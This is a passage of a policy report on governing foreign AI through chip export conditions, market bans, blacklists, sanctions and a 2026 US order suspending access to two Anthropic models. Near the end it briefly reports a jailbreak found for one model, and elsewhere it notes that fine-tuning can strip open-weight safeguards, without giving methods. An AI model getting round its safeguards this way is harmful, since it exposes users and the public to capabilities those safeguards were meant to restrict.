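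The Brazilian government was assessing the rule's impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for giving no reason for Brazil's inclusion on the list. It suggests that the most likely reason is a large data-centre project for TikTok at the port of Pecém. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, points out that the measure allows the US to grant or refuse licences and is not an embargo. It could still affect private data centres that Brazil encourages with tax incentives, and a supercomputer that the federal government plans to buy.

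### What the conditions are meant to protect

A country that supplies chips can attach conditions to make AI development safer, for example by requiring developers to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. It can also use conditions to keep chips from a rival or to reward an ally. So far, American conditions have overwhelmingly served the last two purposes.

| Condition | Where it appeared | Main concern |
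|---|---|---|
| Secure buildings, networks and staff | AI Diffusion Rule, Gulf licences | Theft and diversion |
| Checks for Chinese ownership or control | November 2026 rule | Diversion and remote access |
| Supplier reports on chips for American companies | Exclusion from the five-country requirement | Diversion |
| Help against Iran, investment in the United States | Easing for the Emirates | Political and commercial alignment |
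| Secure storage of closed models | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Theft, with some benefit for safety |

Secure storage has some safety value because a thief could strip a stolen model of its safeguards. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 was also a partial exception, because the two companies gave the US and UAE governments binding assurances that covered responsible development as well as security. By then G42 had also agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese technology company Huawei, which is a condition of geopolitical alignment.

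The US Bureau of Industry and Security defends the November rule partly on the grounds that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction or support cyberattacks, dangers that also worry safety researchers. But it focuses on who has the computing power. An approved company in Abu Dhabi could train a model with the same dangerous abilities, and its exemption from licences doesn't depend on whether anyone tests the model.

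### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes making chip supply conditional on safety, using nuclear controls as the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets safeguards and inspects, and Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to export nuclear material to states without those safeguards. An International AI Agency would do the same for "frontier" AI, meaning the largest and most capable models. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that the agency found compliant.

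To qualify, a state would have to regulate its own developers to the agency's standards. It might require them to notify the government before a very large training run, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and submit it to independent tests. This resembles proposals to certify whole jurisdictions before admitting their AI products, but uncertified states would be denied chips rather than customers. A state that lost its certificate could regain it by complying again.

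Belfield proposes building the system in stages. Governments would first give each leading chip a unique number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. They would then audit suppliers and data centres at random. Later chips would carry hardware that could prove their location or restrict their use. Members would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the last stage. The controls would cover only the best AI chips, which make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips.

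If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all regulated frontier AI, these producers would have reason to join a system that made chip supply conditional. An unsafe model built elsewhere could harm them, and a developer with no rules to follow could undercut their companies. Belfield asks why they would sell chips to a "compute haven", a country that offered developers an escape from regulation as a tax haven offers an escape from tax. If they refused, importers would comply to keep their supply, even if they disliked the system.

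The argument depends on the United States regulating its own laboratories first. It has no federal law of this kind for frontier training, so a haven would have no federal rules to undercut. Until it does, it could not credibly refuse chips to a state for lacking such rules.

Commercial interest is a harder problem. A chip company receives the full price of a sale, while any harm from an unsafe model would be spread across many countries and may never happen. At the price Indosat paid for its Jakarta racks, selling 500,000 chips a year would bring in about $22 billion. The comparison with tax havens is also only partly reassuring, because large economies tolerated the havens for decades despite losing revenue.

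In 2024 Belfield named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that lacked effective frontier regulation and might resent limits on their supply. The United States has since relaxed its limits on the Emirates in return for money and help against Iran, without requiring such regulation. This doesn't refute Belfield, because no agreement was in force and the United States had no safety regime to protect. But it shows that a leading producer can have strong reasons to supply a country that Belfield's agreement would exclude.

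Chip producers have an advantage over an oil cartel, where any member can undercut the others by selling more. Advanced chips need American designs, Dutch machines and usually Taiwanese factories, so a seller that wanted to supply a haven would still need the others' cooperation. A rival with its own complete supply chain would remove this advantage, though Belfield judged in 2024 that such independence was "years if not decades away". By August 2026 Brazil was planning to spend about 2 billion reais on two AI supercomputers, one American and one Chinese, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026). One government machine is far less powerful than a frontier cluster, but Brazil already has a Chinese alternative to consider when Washington delays a licence. Safety conditions would make that alternative more attractive to any developer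 that wanted to avoid tests.

Importers may also object to depending on other states' permission. Belfield concedes that the agreement could be criticized, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty long has been, for unfairly dividing the world into those who may have a powerful technology and those who may not. The reaction to the AI Diffusion Rule suggests that friendly governments would make the same criticism. A safety standard would be easier to defend than that rule's named list of allies, because any country could meet it. Even China could in principle qualify for chips by accepting verification, which the existing controls don't allow. But Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to start without China, and an agency of American allies would struggle to persuade others that its certificates were about safety.

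Another difficulty is that these institutions may take years or decades to establish, as Belfield accepts. Belfield notes that the nuclear agency agreed its model for inspections thirteen years after its founding. The computation needed for a given model would fall by a factor of more than a million over that period, even at the lowest rate of efficiency gains that Barnett cites. The AI agency would therefore have to keep lowering its limits and eventually monitor far more than the largest data centres.

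Even perfect certification gives suppliers less leverage once the chips have arrived. North Korea, for example, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Belfield responds that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. That is true for a country trying to lead in AI, but one content to train last year's most dangerous model could keep using the chips it had.

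An exporter could keep some control over chips after delivery by building it into the hardware. In one design Belfield discusses, a chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving a cryptographically signed approval from another party. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine similar licences with export controls and production quotas. It would stop training above a set amount of computation anywhere, including in the producing countries. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and that some of the hardware is not ready. A host would also have to accept chips that a foreign authority could switch off, and a Chinese supplier could win its business by selling chips without that feature.

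## Barring a foreign developer's products from the market

A government that makes no chips can still decide what its own residents and companies may buy. A foreign developer that wants those customers must then accept the government's rules or leave. The developer gains by complying when

*q* × *b* × *V* > *C*,

where *V* is its yearly profit from the market, *b* is the share of that profit a ban would really stop, *q* is the chance that the government imposes the ban and keeps it, and *C* is the yearly cost of complying.

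Suppose a hypothetical developer makes a profit of €200 million a year in a market. If a ban would eliminate 90 percent of that profit, and the developer sees a 30 percent chance of a lasting ban, its expected loss from refusing to comply is €54 million a year. It should therefore accept rules that cost €40 million a year. If customers could easily get the product another way and a ban would eliminate only 20 percent of the profit, the expected loss would be €12 million, and the developer would do better to refuse and risk a ban. If the rules cost more than €200 million a year, it would leave the market even if a ban were certain.

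Since 2024, Meta's licences for Llama models that handle images as well as text have withheld rights from companies based in the European Union. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable.

A ban also takes a product away from people who chose it, so a threat to ban the best model on the market is less believable than a threat to ban one of many similar models.

### Government devices

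A government can most easily enforce a ban that covers only its own computers, because it only has to give orders to its own staff and suppliers. Texas, New York and Virginia imposed such bans on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025, soon after its R1 model made it famous. The Governor of Virginia's *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025) covers devices the state owns or leases and the networks it runs. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas proposed bans that would also cover other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

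The federal government followed in 2026 under a 2018 law on the security of its suppliers. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), a council of agencies reviews a supplier and makes a recommendation, and the Department of Homeland Security can then exclude the supplier from civilian agencies. The Defense Department and the director of national intelligence can do the same for their own agencies.

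DHS issued its DeepSeek order on 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The department's concerns included DeepSeek's servers in China and security flaws in its iPhone app, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception, and if that period ran from July, it ended four weeks before DHS published the order.

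The order does not restrict private use, and the lost sales probably matter little to a developer that gives its models away. They matter more to an American software company that sells federal agencies a product built on DeepSeek's models. Such a company may find it simplest to switch to another model for all its customers. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that agencies will have trouble finding the products that use DeepSeek.

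### Data-protection orders and app stores

European regulators acted against DeepSeek's public service. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies abroad if they offer services to people in the EU, and it restricts the transfer of personal data to countries such as China. A company with no establishment in the EU has no single lead regulator, so each country's authority can act against it separately.

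Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante found that registered users in Italy could still log in through the website. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) therefore ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order found, among other violations, that the company stored data in China without the required safeguards and had not appointed a representative in the EU.

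The authority addressed the order only to two DeepSeek companies in China and had no obvious way to make them obey. It did not tell Italian internet providers to block the website. DeepSeek had stopped offering new downloads through the Italian app stores before the order, while denying that EU law applied to it.

DeepSeek was more cooperative in a later Italian case, in which the Italian Competition Authority (2026) investigated whether the company gave users enough warning that its models can produce false information. DeepSeek agreed to put a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window, improve the information it gives before registration, and invest in reducing such errors. The authority accepted these binding commitments in December 2025, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, and closed the case without finding an infringement.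 The Italian-language warning suggests that DeepSeek still expected Italian users despite the data-protection order.

The consumer authority asked for a warning, which costs almost nothing, whereas moving data storage out of China would be expensive and could bring DeepSeek into conflict with its own government. This fits the research on sanctions, where modest demands succeed more often than major ones.

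The value of the market probably matters too. In March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it within a month after adding privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. OpenAI was building a paid business across Europe and had much more to lose than DeepSeek. Even DeepSeek made changes for South Korea, where the privacy regulator had new downloads of its app suspended in February 2025, though existing users kept their access. The regulator had made clear that the app could return once DeepSeek fixed the problems, and it returned in late April with a revised privacy policy.

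The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) tried to bar DeepSeek's apps from Germany through the app stores. In May 2025 the commissioner asked DeepSeek to either withdraw the apps from Germany, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. In June the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that lets anyone report illegal content to a platform.

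Apple and Google have offices and assets in the EU, so they are much easier to pressure than a company in Hangzhou. But such a notice isn't binding, and the platform decides whether to act on it. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that in August the app was still available, Google had refused to remove it and Apple had not answered. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should judge complicated disputes over data transfers. A binding order to the stores would have avoided both the refusal and this objection.

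### American powers over foreign technology

Under a 2019 executive order, the US Commerce Department can ban information and communications technology from the whole American market if the company supplying it is under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. It first used this power to ban a company's products in June 2024, when it ordered the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to stop selling software in the United States and, from the end of September, to stop updating copies already there. Kaspersky closed its American business. Customers could keep using the software, but antivirus software is of little use without updates. Stopping updates would have less effect on people using a downloaded AI model, which works as well as before without them.

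The department's rules for this power cover AI, but as of October 2026 DeepSeek faced no nationwide ban. One obstacle may be that the 2019 order rests on emergency economic powers, which do not let the president restrict "informational materials". Courts relied partly on that exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. DeepSeek could argue that a chatbot's answers are also informational materials.

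Congress avoided the problem with TikTok by passing a specific law in April 2024, which gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's US business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or as much as $850 billion for about 170 million American users. Unlike in Berlin, Apple and Google removed the app, doing so the day before the deadline. TikTok also shut down for American users, but it returned in less than a day because President Trump promised not to enforce the law while he looked for a buyer.

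Apple and Google restored the app in February. ByteDance gave up control of the US operations only in January 2026, a year after the deadline, to keep the app in a market worth billions of dollars a year. The law had placed the duty on American companies that could not risk ignoring it, but it put less pressure on ByteDance whenever the president postponed enforcement.

### The EU AI Act's reach abroad

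The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign suppliers and users of AI systems if the output is used in the EU. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and adopt a copyright policy, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative there. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

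The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

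| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on sexualised AI deepfakes | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 |
| Commission powers to evaluate, restrict or withdraw those models and fine their developers | In force since 2 August 2026 |
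| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Postponed to December 2027 or later |

Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) covers the newest of these rules. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or withdrawn any general-purpose model in its first four months with that power. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models came out before August 2025, so they have until August 2027 to comply. V3 is also well below the computing threshold for systemic risk.

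No comparable market imposes similar duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 countries, all without a frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were binding law, and outside the EU none required developers to evaluate their models. A foreign developer can therefore leave most of these markets out of its safety planning. It need only decide whether to meet the European rules and, if so, whether to do so everywhere or just in Europe.

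The GDPR led many companies to adopt European privacy practices worldwide, because running separate data systems for Europe cost more than using one system everywhere. The AI Act may not have the same effect. Schwab and colleagues review the argument that a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and supply the extra documents only to European customers. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers apply to the model itself, so a company that has tested and secured a model for Europe has also done so for customers elsewhere.

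The second argument is stronger for safety tests and protection against theft, since a developer has little reason to undo them elsewhere. It is weaker for restrictions on what a model will do, because a developer can filter requests from European users differently. It applies only to developers that want European customers enough to comply.

Schwab and colleagues also discuss analyst Anton Leicht's view that the Act has faltered and that enforcing it against leading developers is politically fragile. The Commission would find it hard to withdraw a leading American model that European companies depend on, particularly while Washington threatens to retaliate against EU digital rules. A Chinese model with few European customers would be an easier target, but its developer would also have less to lose by ignoring an order to withdraw it.

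### Certifying countries instead of companies

Many of these weaknesses would matter less if a large group of countries imposed the same ban. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions. It would check whether a country had adopted suitable rules and could enforce them, and the country's own regulator would oversee its companies. Members would then refuse to import goods "whose supply chains embody AI from non-IAIO-certified jurisdictions". They could also refuse to export chips to uncertified jurisdictions, as Belfield later proposed under the Secure Chips Agreement.

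In one version of the standards, a country would have to license the development of any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips. A cluster at the American threshold for remote access, 12 million TPP, could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days. Trager and colleagues expect the organisation to adjust the training threshold as algorithms improve. The system would not cover military AI.

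International rules often fail because no state wants to pay for punishing an offender. Suppose that barring an uncertified country's products costs a member €1 billion a year in lost trade. The ban makes the world safer, but most of the benefit goes to other countries, and the member's share is worth only €300 million. If it can choose, the member will leave enforcement to the others, who have the same reason not to act.

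Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept importing from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets. If its exports to those markets earned it €10 billion a year, it would rather accept a €1 billion loss from ending the imports. Enforcement then becomes the default, and states that want to spare an offender face the collective-action problem of organising a change in the rules.

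The threat depends on the size of the markets behind it. Small states could not start such a system alone, and the departure of one or two large members could lead others to leave. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also that a binding version needs more political will at the start than one that merely asks members to enforce. Since the United States has no such federal law, the organisation would have to either refuse it a certificate and persuade the other members to give up American models, which include many of the best, or set a standard low enough for the United States to pass. The import bans would also have to survive a challenge under world trade law.

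The proposal draws on three existing systems in which an international body assesses countries but leaves the penalties to others.

| System | What the international body does | Who applies the pressure | What makes violations visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Audits each state's oversight of its airlines | National regulators that restrict foreign airlines | An aircraft has to land at an airport |
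| Shipping | Audits member states | Ports that detain ships or turn them away | A ship has to enter a port |
| Money laundering | Assesses laws and their results, and lists weak jurisdictions | Governments and banks that demand extra checks | Banks keep records of payments |

Mexico's experience shows that this pressure can work on a sizeable country. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's oversight of its airlines fell short of the international standard. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. Trager and colleagues also cite research that found treaties linked to trade are much more likely than other treaties to achieve their aims. Some of that difference may arise because governments agree to trade penalties mainly in treaties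 they already intend to keep.

An AI model may leave no trace in the goods it helped to make, whereas an inspector can see where an aircraft is registered. A chatbot that sends its users' questions to a server in an uncertified country is fairly easy to spot. If an accounting program uses the same model through a reseller, the importer may have to ask the manufacturer which model it uses. If engineers used the model to write a car's braking software, the finished code may look like any other code, and an inspector could trace its origin only through the manufacturer's records.

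The timber trade has a similar problem, because certified wood looks the same as uncertified wood. Its auditors track the wood from owner to owner, and Trager and colleagues suggest that marks on digital files could help do the same for AI. But digital files, unlike timber, can be copied. Auditors could check large suppliers' contracts and computer logs, and penalties for false declarations would encourage those companies to be careful. Auditors would still miss a lot of use by small firms and individual employees. The DHS order on DeepSeek raises the same difficulty on a much smaller scale, for buyers who can at least demand answers from their suppliers.

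### Why open weights weaken a ban

A market ban is weakest against an open-weight model. If anyone may run the model without paying, the developer earns much less from a country's customers than the model is worth to them, so the threat of exclusion puts less pressure on the developer. The ban also prevents less use, because other companies can offer the model and people can keep the copies they have.

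Companies outside China quickly began offering DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft added it to its cloud service on 29 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that EU law did not apply to the company, and Amazon followed a day later. In February the American search company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Neither DeepSeek's withdrawal from Italian app stores nor the regulator's order covered these services.

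Whether hosting by another company defeats the ban depends on the ban's purpose. If a European company runs R1 on a server in Frankfurt, its customers' data need not go to China, which meets a data-protection authority's concern. Changing the host doesn't help if the government objects to what the model can do. The new host also may not keep the original safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Santana Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that training on a few dozen examples can remove them in minutes. If the developer responds to pressure by releasing a safer version, it can't recall the old one.

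Santana Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative mainly move people to places where regulators see less. By 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than two million public models, and free programs let people run smaller ones on ordinary computers. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that year, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Because that figure includes suspicions and concerns company rules, it is a poor guide to how many people would disobey a law, but it does suggest that plenty of use can continue despite a ban.

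A government can recover some control by giving orders to the companies that host a model. Few people can run the largest models at home. Kimi K3 needs about sixteen Blackwell chips, so most of its users depend on cloud companies, and a government can fine those that operate on its territory. The EU has a partial rule of this kind. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that builds another developer's model into a product for sale in the EU takes on the developer's duties if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution. The company may lack the records needed to document someone else's training run, which gives it a good reason to choose a different model.

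A market ban would keep a foreign developer's model out of most ordinary products, but it would not stop a criminal group from renting sixteen chips in another country and using the model against the people the ban was meant to protect.

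## Blacklisting companies and cutting off finance and models

A market ban cuts a foreign developer off from customers. A government can also order suppliers, banks and investors to stop dealing with a particular company, usually by putting it on a list. The United States keeps several such lists, and a company can be on more than one.

### What each list forbids

| Measure | What it forbids | Who must obey | How a company gets out |
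|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce) | Supplying items covered by US export law without a licence | Anyone in the world who handles those items | A committee of departments agrees unanimously |
| Blocking list (Treasury) | Nearly all dealings, including any use of assets within US reach | Americans, and foreigners whose dealings pass through US banks | The Treasury grants a petition, or a court overturns the listing |
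| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list (Treasury) | Buying or selling the company's publicly traded securities | American investors | As for the blocking list |
| Chinese military companies list (Pentagon) | Defense Department contracts with the company and, from June 2027, purchases that contain its products | The Defense Department and its contractors | The Pentagon removes it, or a court orders removal |
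| Outbound investment rule (Treasury) | New investment in Chinese companies doing certain AI, chip or quantum work | American investors and the foreign companies they control | It stops the restricted work, since the rule names no companies |

The Entity List is the blacklist that has mattered most to AI companies. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. A listed company can ask in writing to be removed. The test, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Section 744.11*, is whether it has stopped the conduct that got it listed and is unlikely to resume it. But any one department can block removal, so an official who wants to reward better behaviour can't promise it.

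The committee doesn't have to find that a company broke the law. When it listed the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six other firms in November 2026, it cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, without stating that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS will presume denial when anyone applies for a licence to supply the seven firms.

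Diplomacy can matter as much as evidence in decisions to blacklist companies. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of US departments had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, S&P Global (2026) cited a finding that BIS had made no additions since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008. The November listings included Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, but not Alibaba itself.

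A listing doesn't automatically cover a company's subsidiaries. The affiliates rule of September 2025 would extend it to any company at least half owned by listed owners, counting their stakes together (BIS 2025). BIS suspended the rule during a trade truce with China and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. On the day the original suspension began, the government also removed a Chinese company and six of its aliases from the list, according to PRIA's *US Removes Chinese Firm from Export Blacklist for Smoother Trade*.

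The outbound investment rule, in force since January 2025, requires American investors to determine for themselves which Chinese companies it covers. They may not make new investments in companies that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences). They must notify the Treasury of investments in developers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so on training compute alone, an investment in its developer would have required only a notification. The rule generally lets Americans buy publicly traded shares because the Treasury is less concerned about the money than about the management help and contacts that come with American venture capital.

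The Pentagon's list has the mildest direct effect, because Chinese AI developers have few Pentagon contracts to lose, but it can still frighten investors. Shares in Tencent, which makes games, the WeChat app and AI models, fell about 7 percent in Hong Kong after the Pentagon listed the company in January 2025. Companies can challenge their listing in court. The phone maker Xiaomi won an injunction against an earlier version of the list in March 2021 and was removed two months later. The drone maker DJI lost its case in September 2025.

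### What SenseTime, Zhipu and Inspur did after listing

SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for facial recognition, has been on the Entity List since October 2019. The US government accused it of helping to repress Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The entry named SenseTime's main Beijing company, and SenseTime held that the restrictions did not apply to the rest of the group. Even the affiliates rule would not entirely close that gap, because it covers companies a listed firm owns but not its parent or sister companies.

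In December 2021 the US Treasury put SenseTime on its investment blacklist, days before the company was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and completed it before the end of the month, raising about $740 million. Chinese state-backed funds were among the largest buyers. In 2023 SenseTime released its own large language models.

The US Commerce Department blacklisted Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai), a Beijing developer of language models, in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. A year later it raised about $560 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange and released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips.

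The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Zhipu later missed a planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed American developers' defences against copying, and said the new limits on rented computing power could delay the model further. Neither obstacle depends on Zhipu being on the Entity List.

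The server maker Inspur shows how much a listed group can do through unlisted affiliates. Commerce listed the parent, Inspur Group, in March 2023, but not its main server business, a separate company whose revenue grew 74 percent in 2024 to about 115 billion yuan ($16 billion). Commerce added that company and several other subsidiaries in March 2025, but not Aivres, the American affiliate that supplied the Blackwell racks in Jakarta.

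Listing also seems to push companies to do more of their own research. Junhan Wang, Xibao Li and Yanbo Wang (2026), in *Geopolitical tensions with the US accelerate Chinese firms' leveraging of science*, found that Chinese companies on the Entity List drew more on scientific papers in their patents and published more papers themselves. More research doesn't necessarily mean a company is better off. SenseTime, Zhipu and Inspur all still found money and suppliers, though they might have grown faster without the restrictions.

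### Financial sanctions on companies that run computers

The closest precedents for financial sanctions on a compute operator come from cryptocurrency and cybercrime. BitRiver ran large data centres in Russia that hosted other people's cryptocurrency-mining machines. In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Treasury blocked BitRiver's Swiss holding company and ten Russian subsidiaries, the first time it had sanctioned a cryptocurrency-mining company. An executive order already allowed sanctions on anyone working in Russia's technology sector, so the Treasury did not need to accuse BitRiver of a crime. Treasury officials thought mining companies were vulnerable because they relied on imported computers and payments in ordinary currency, and AI data centres rely on both too.

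BitRiver lost Western customers, including the American company Compass Mining, which ended its contract and tried to sell about $30 million of mining machines in Siberia. But BitRiver kept expanding with Russian customers for several years. In early 2026 a Russian court opened insolvency proceedings against its parent company, and its founder faced tax charges. By then, unpaid debts and Russian limits on mining seem to have hurt BitRiver more than the Treasury's sanctions had.

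"Bulletproof" hosting companies rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints about abuse. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned one of them, Zservers, based in the Siberian city of Barnaul, for providing hosting to the ransomware group LockBit. The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, of St Petersburg, that July. In November the three governments sanctioned another St Petersburg host, Media Land.

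Aeza re-emerged quickly. Within weeks of the sanctions, it began moving its internet addresses to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, and it also used companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan. The Treasury blocked all three in November, more than four months after it had blocked Aeza. Zservers suffered more visible damage from the Dutch police, who seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam within days of the sanctions. They could do so because the building was in their jurisdiction.

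An AI company would probably find it harder than a bulletproof host to start again under a new name. The host needs only ordinary servers and some internet addresses, and its customers can pay in cryptocurrency. Indosat's 32 racks in Jakarta cost about $100 million, and a buyer on that scale usually needs banks and a supplier that will ask questions. But Megaspeed's rapid rise showed that those questions don't always stop the buyer.

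### Sanctions and published software

Financial sanctions are much weaker against something the target has already published. Most use the same emergency economic powers as the first attempt to ban TikTok, so the exemption for "informational materials" applies to them too. The Treasury has long interpreted this exemption as covering finished works but not work made to order for a customer. Export law separately excludes published software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces both limits to the constitutional protection of free access to information.

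A court set another limit in a case about Tornado Cash, a program that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to make it harder to trace. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and the Treasury put it on the blocking list in August 2022. The program ran on the Ethereum network as "smart contracts", code that carries out transactions automatically. Its developers had given up the power to change or remove some of these contracts.

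In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts. The law let the government block foreign "property", and the court reasoned that nobody could own the code because nobody could control it or keep others from using it. It noted that the contracts still worked for anyone, including North Korea. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025. The ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and left the Treasury free to sanction people and companies that profit from such software.

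The effect of these limits on open-weight models must be inferred. If the Treasury blocked DeepSeek, Americans would have to stop paying for its online service, and an American website that hosted DeepSeek's account might be providing a prohibited service. An American company that had already downloaded the R1 model could probably keep running it, because that involves no dealings with DeepSeek. New downloads of a finished, free model might fall under the informational-materials exemption, though the government could argue that a model's parameters are a tool for a computer to run, not something for a person to read. The case for exempting a version adapted for one customer would be weaker.

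The Tornado Cash ruling would probably help DeepSeek less than it first appears. A developer may hold copyright in a model and can change the licence for later versions, so a court could well treat the model as property. Even if it did, the government would have no practical way to withdraw copies already released. The Entity List would not stop Americans from downloading the model either, because it restricts what a listed company receives, not what it supplies.

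### The June 2026 order to withhold two models

A government can also stop its own companies from letting foreigners use their models. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic had two new models with the same underlying capabilities: Mythos 5, for selected organisations, and Fable 5, which had more safeguards and was for the general public. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff.

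Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not quickly distinguish foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, for Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Government officials feared that it gave users access to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic said the method worked only in narrow circumstances, had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and revealed no abilities that other public models lacked.

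Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, the method by which the government restricted Nvidia's H20 in 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters usually require chip companies to get licences for sales to particular customers. This one applied to nearly everyone in the world who was not American. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies its two legal grounds:

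- a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- a rule that lets BIS require licences where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

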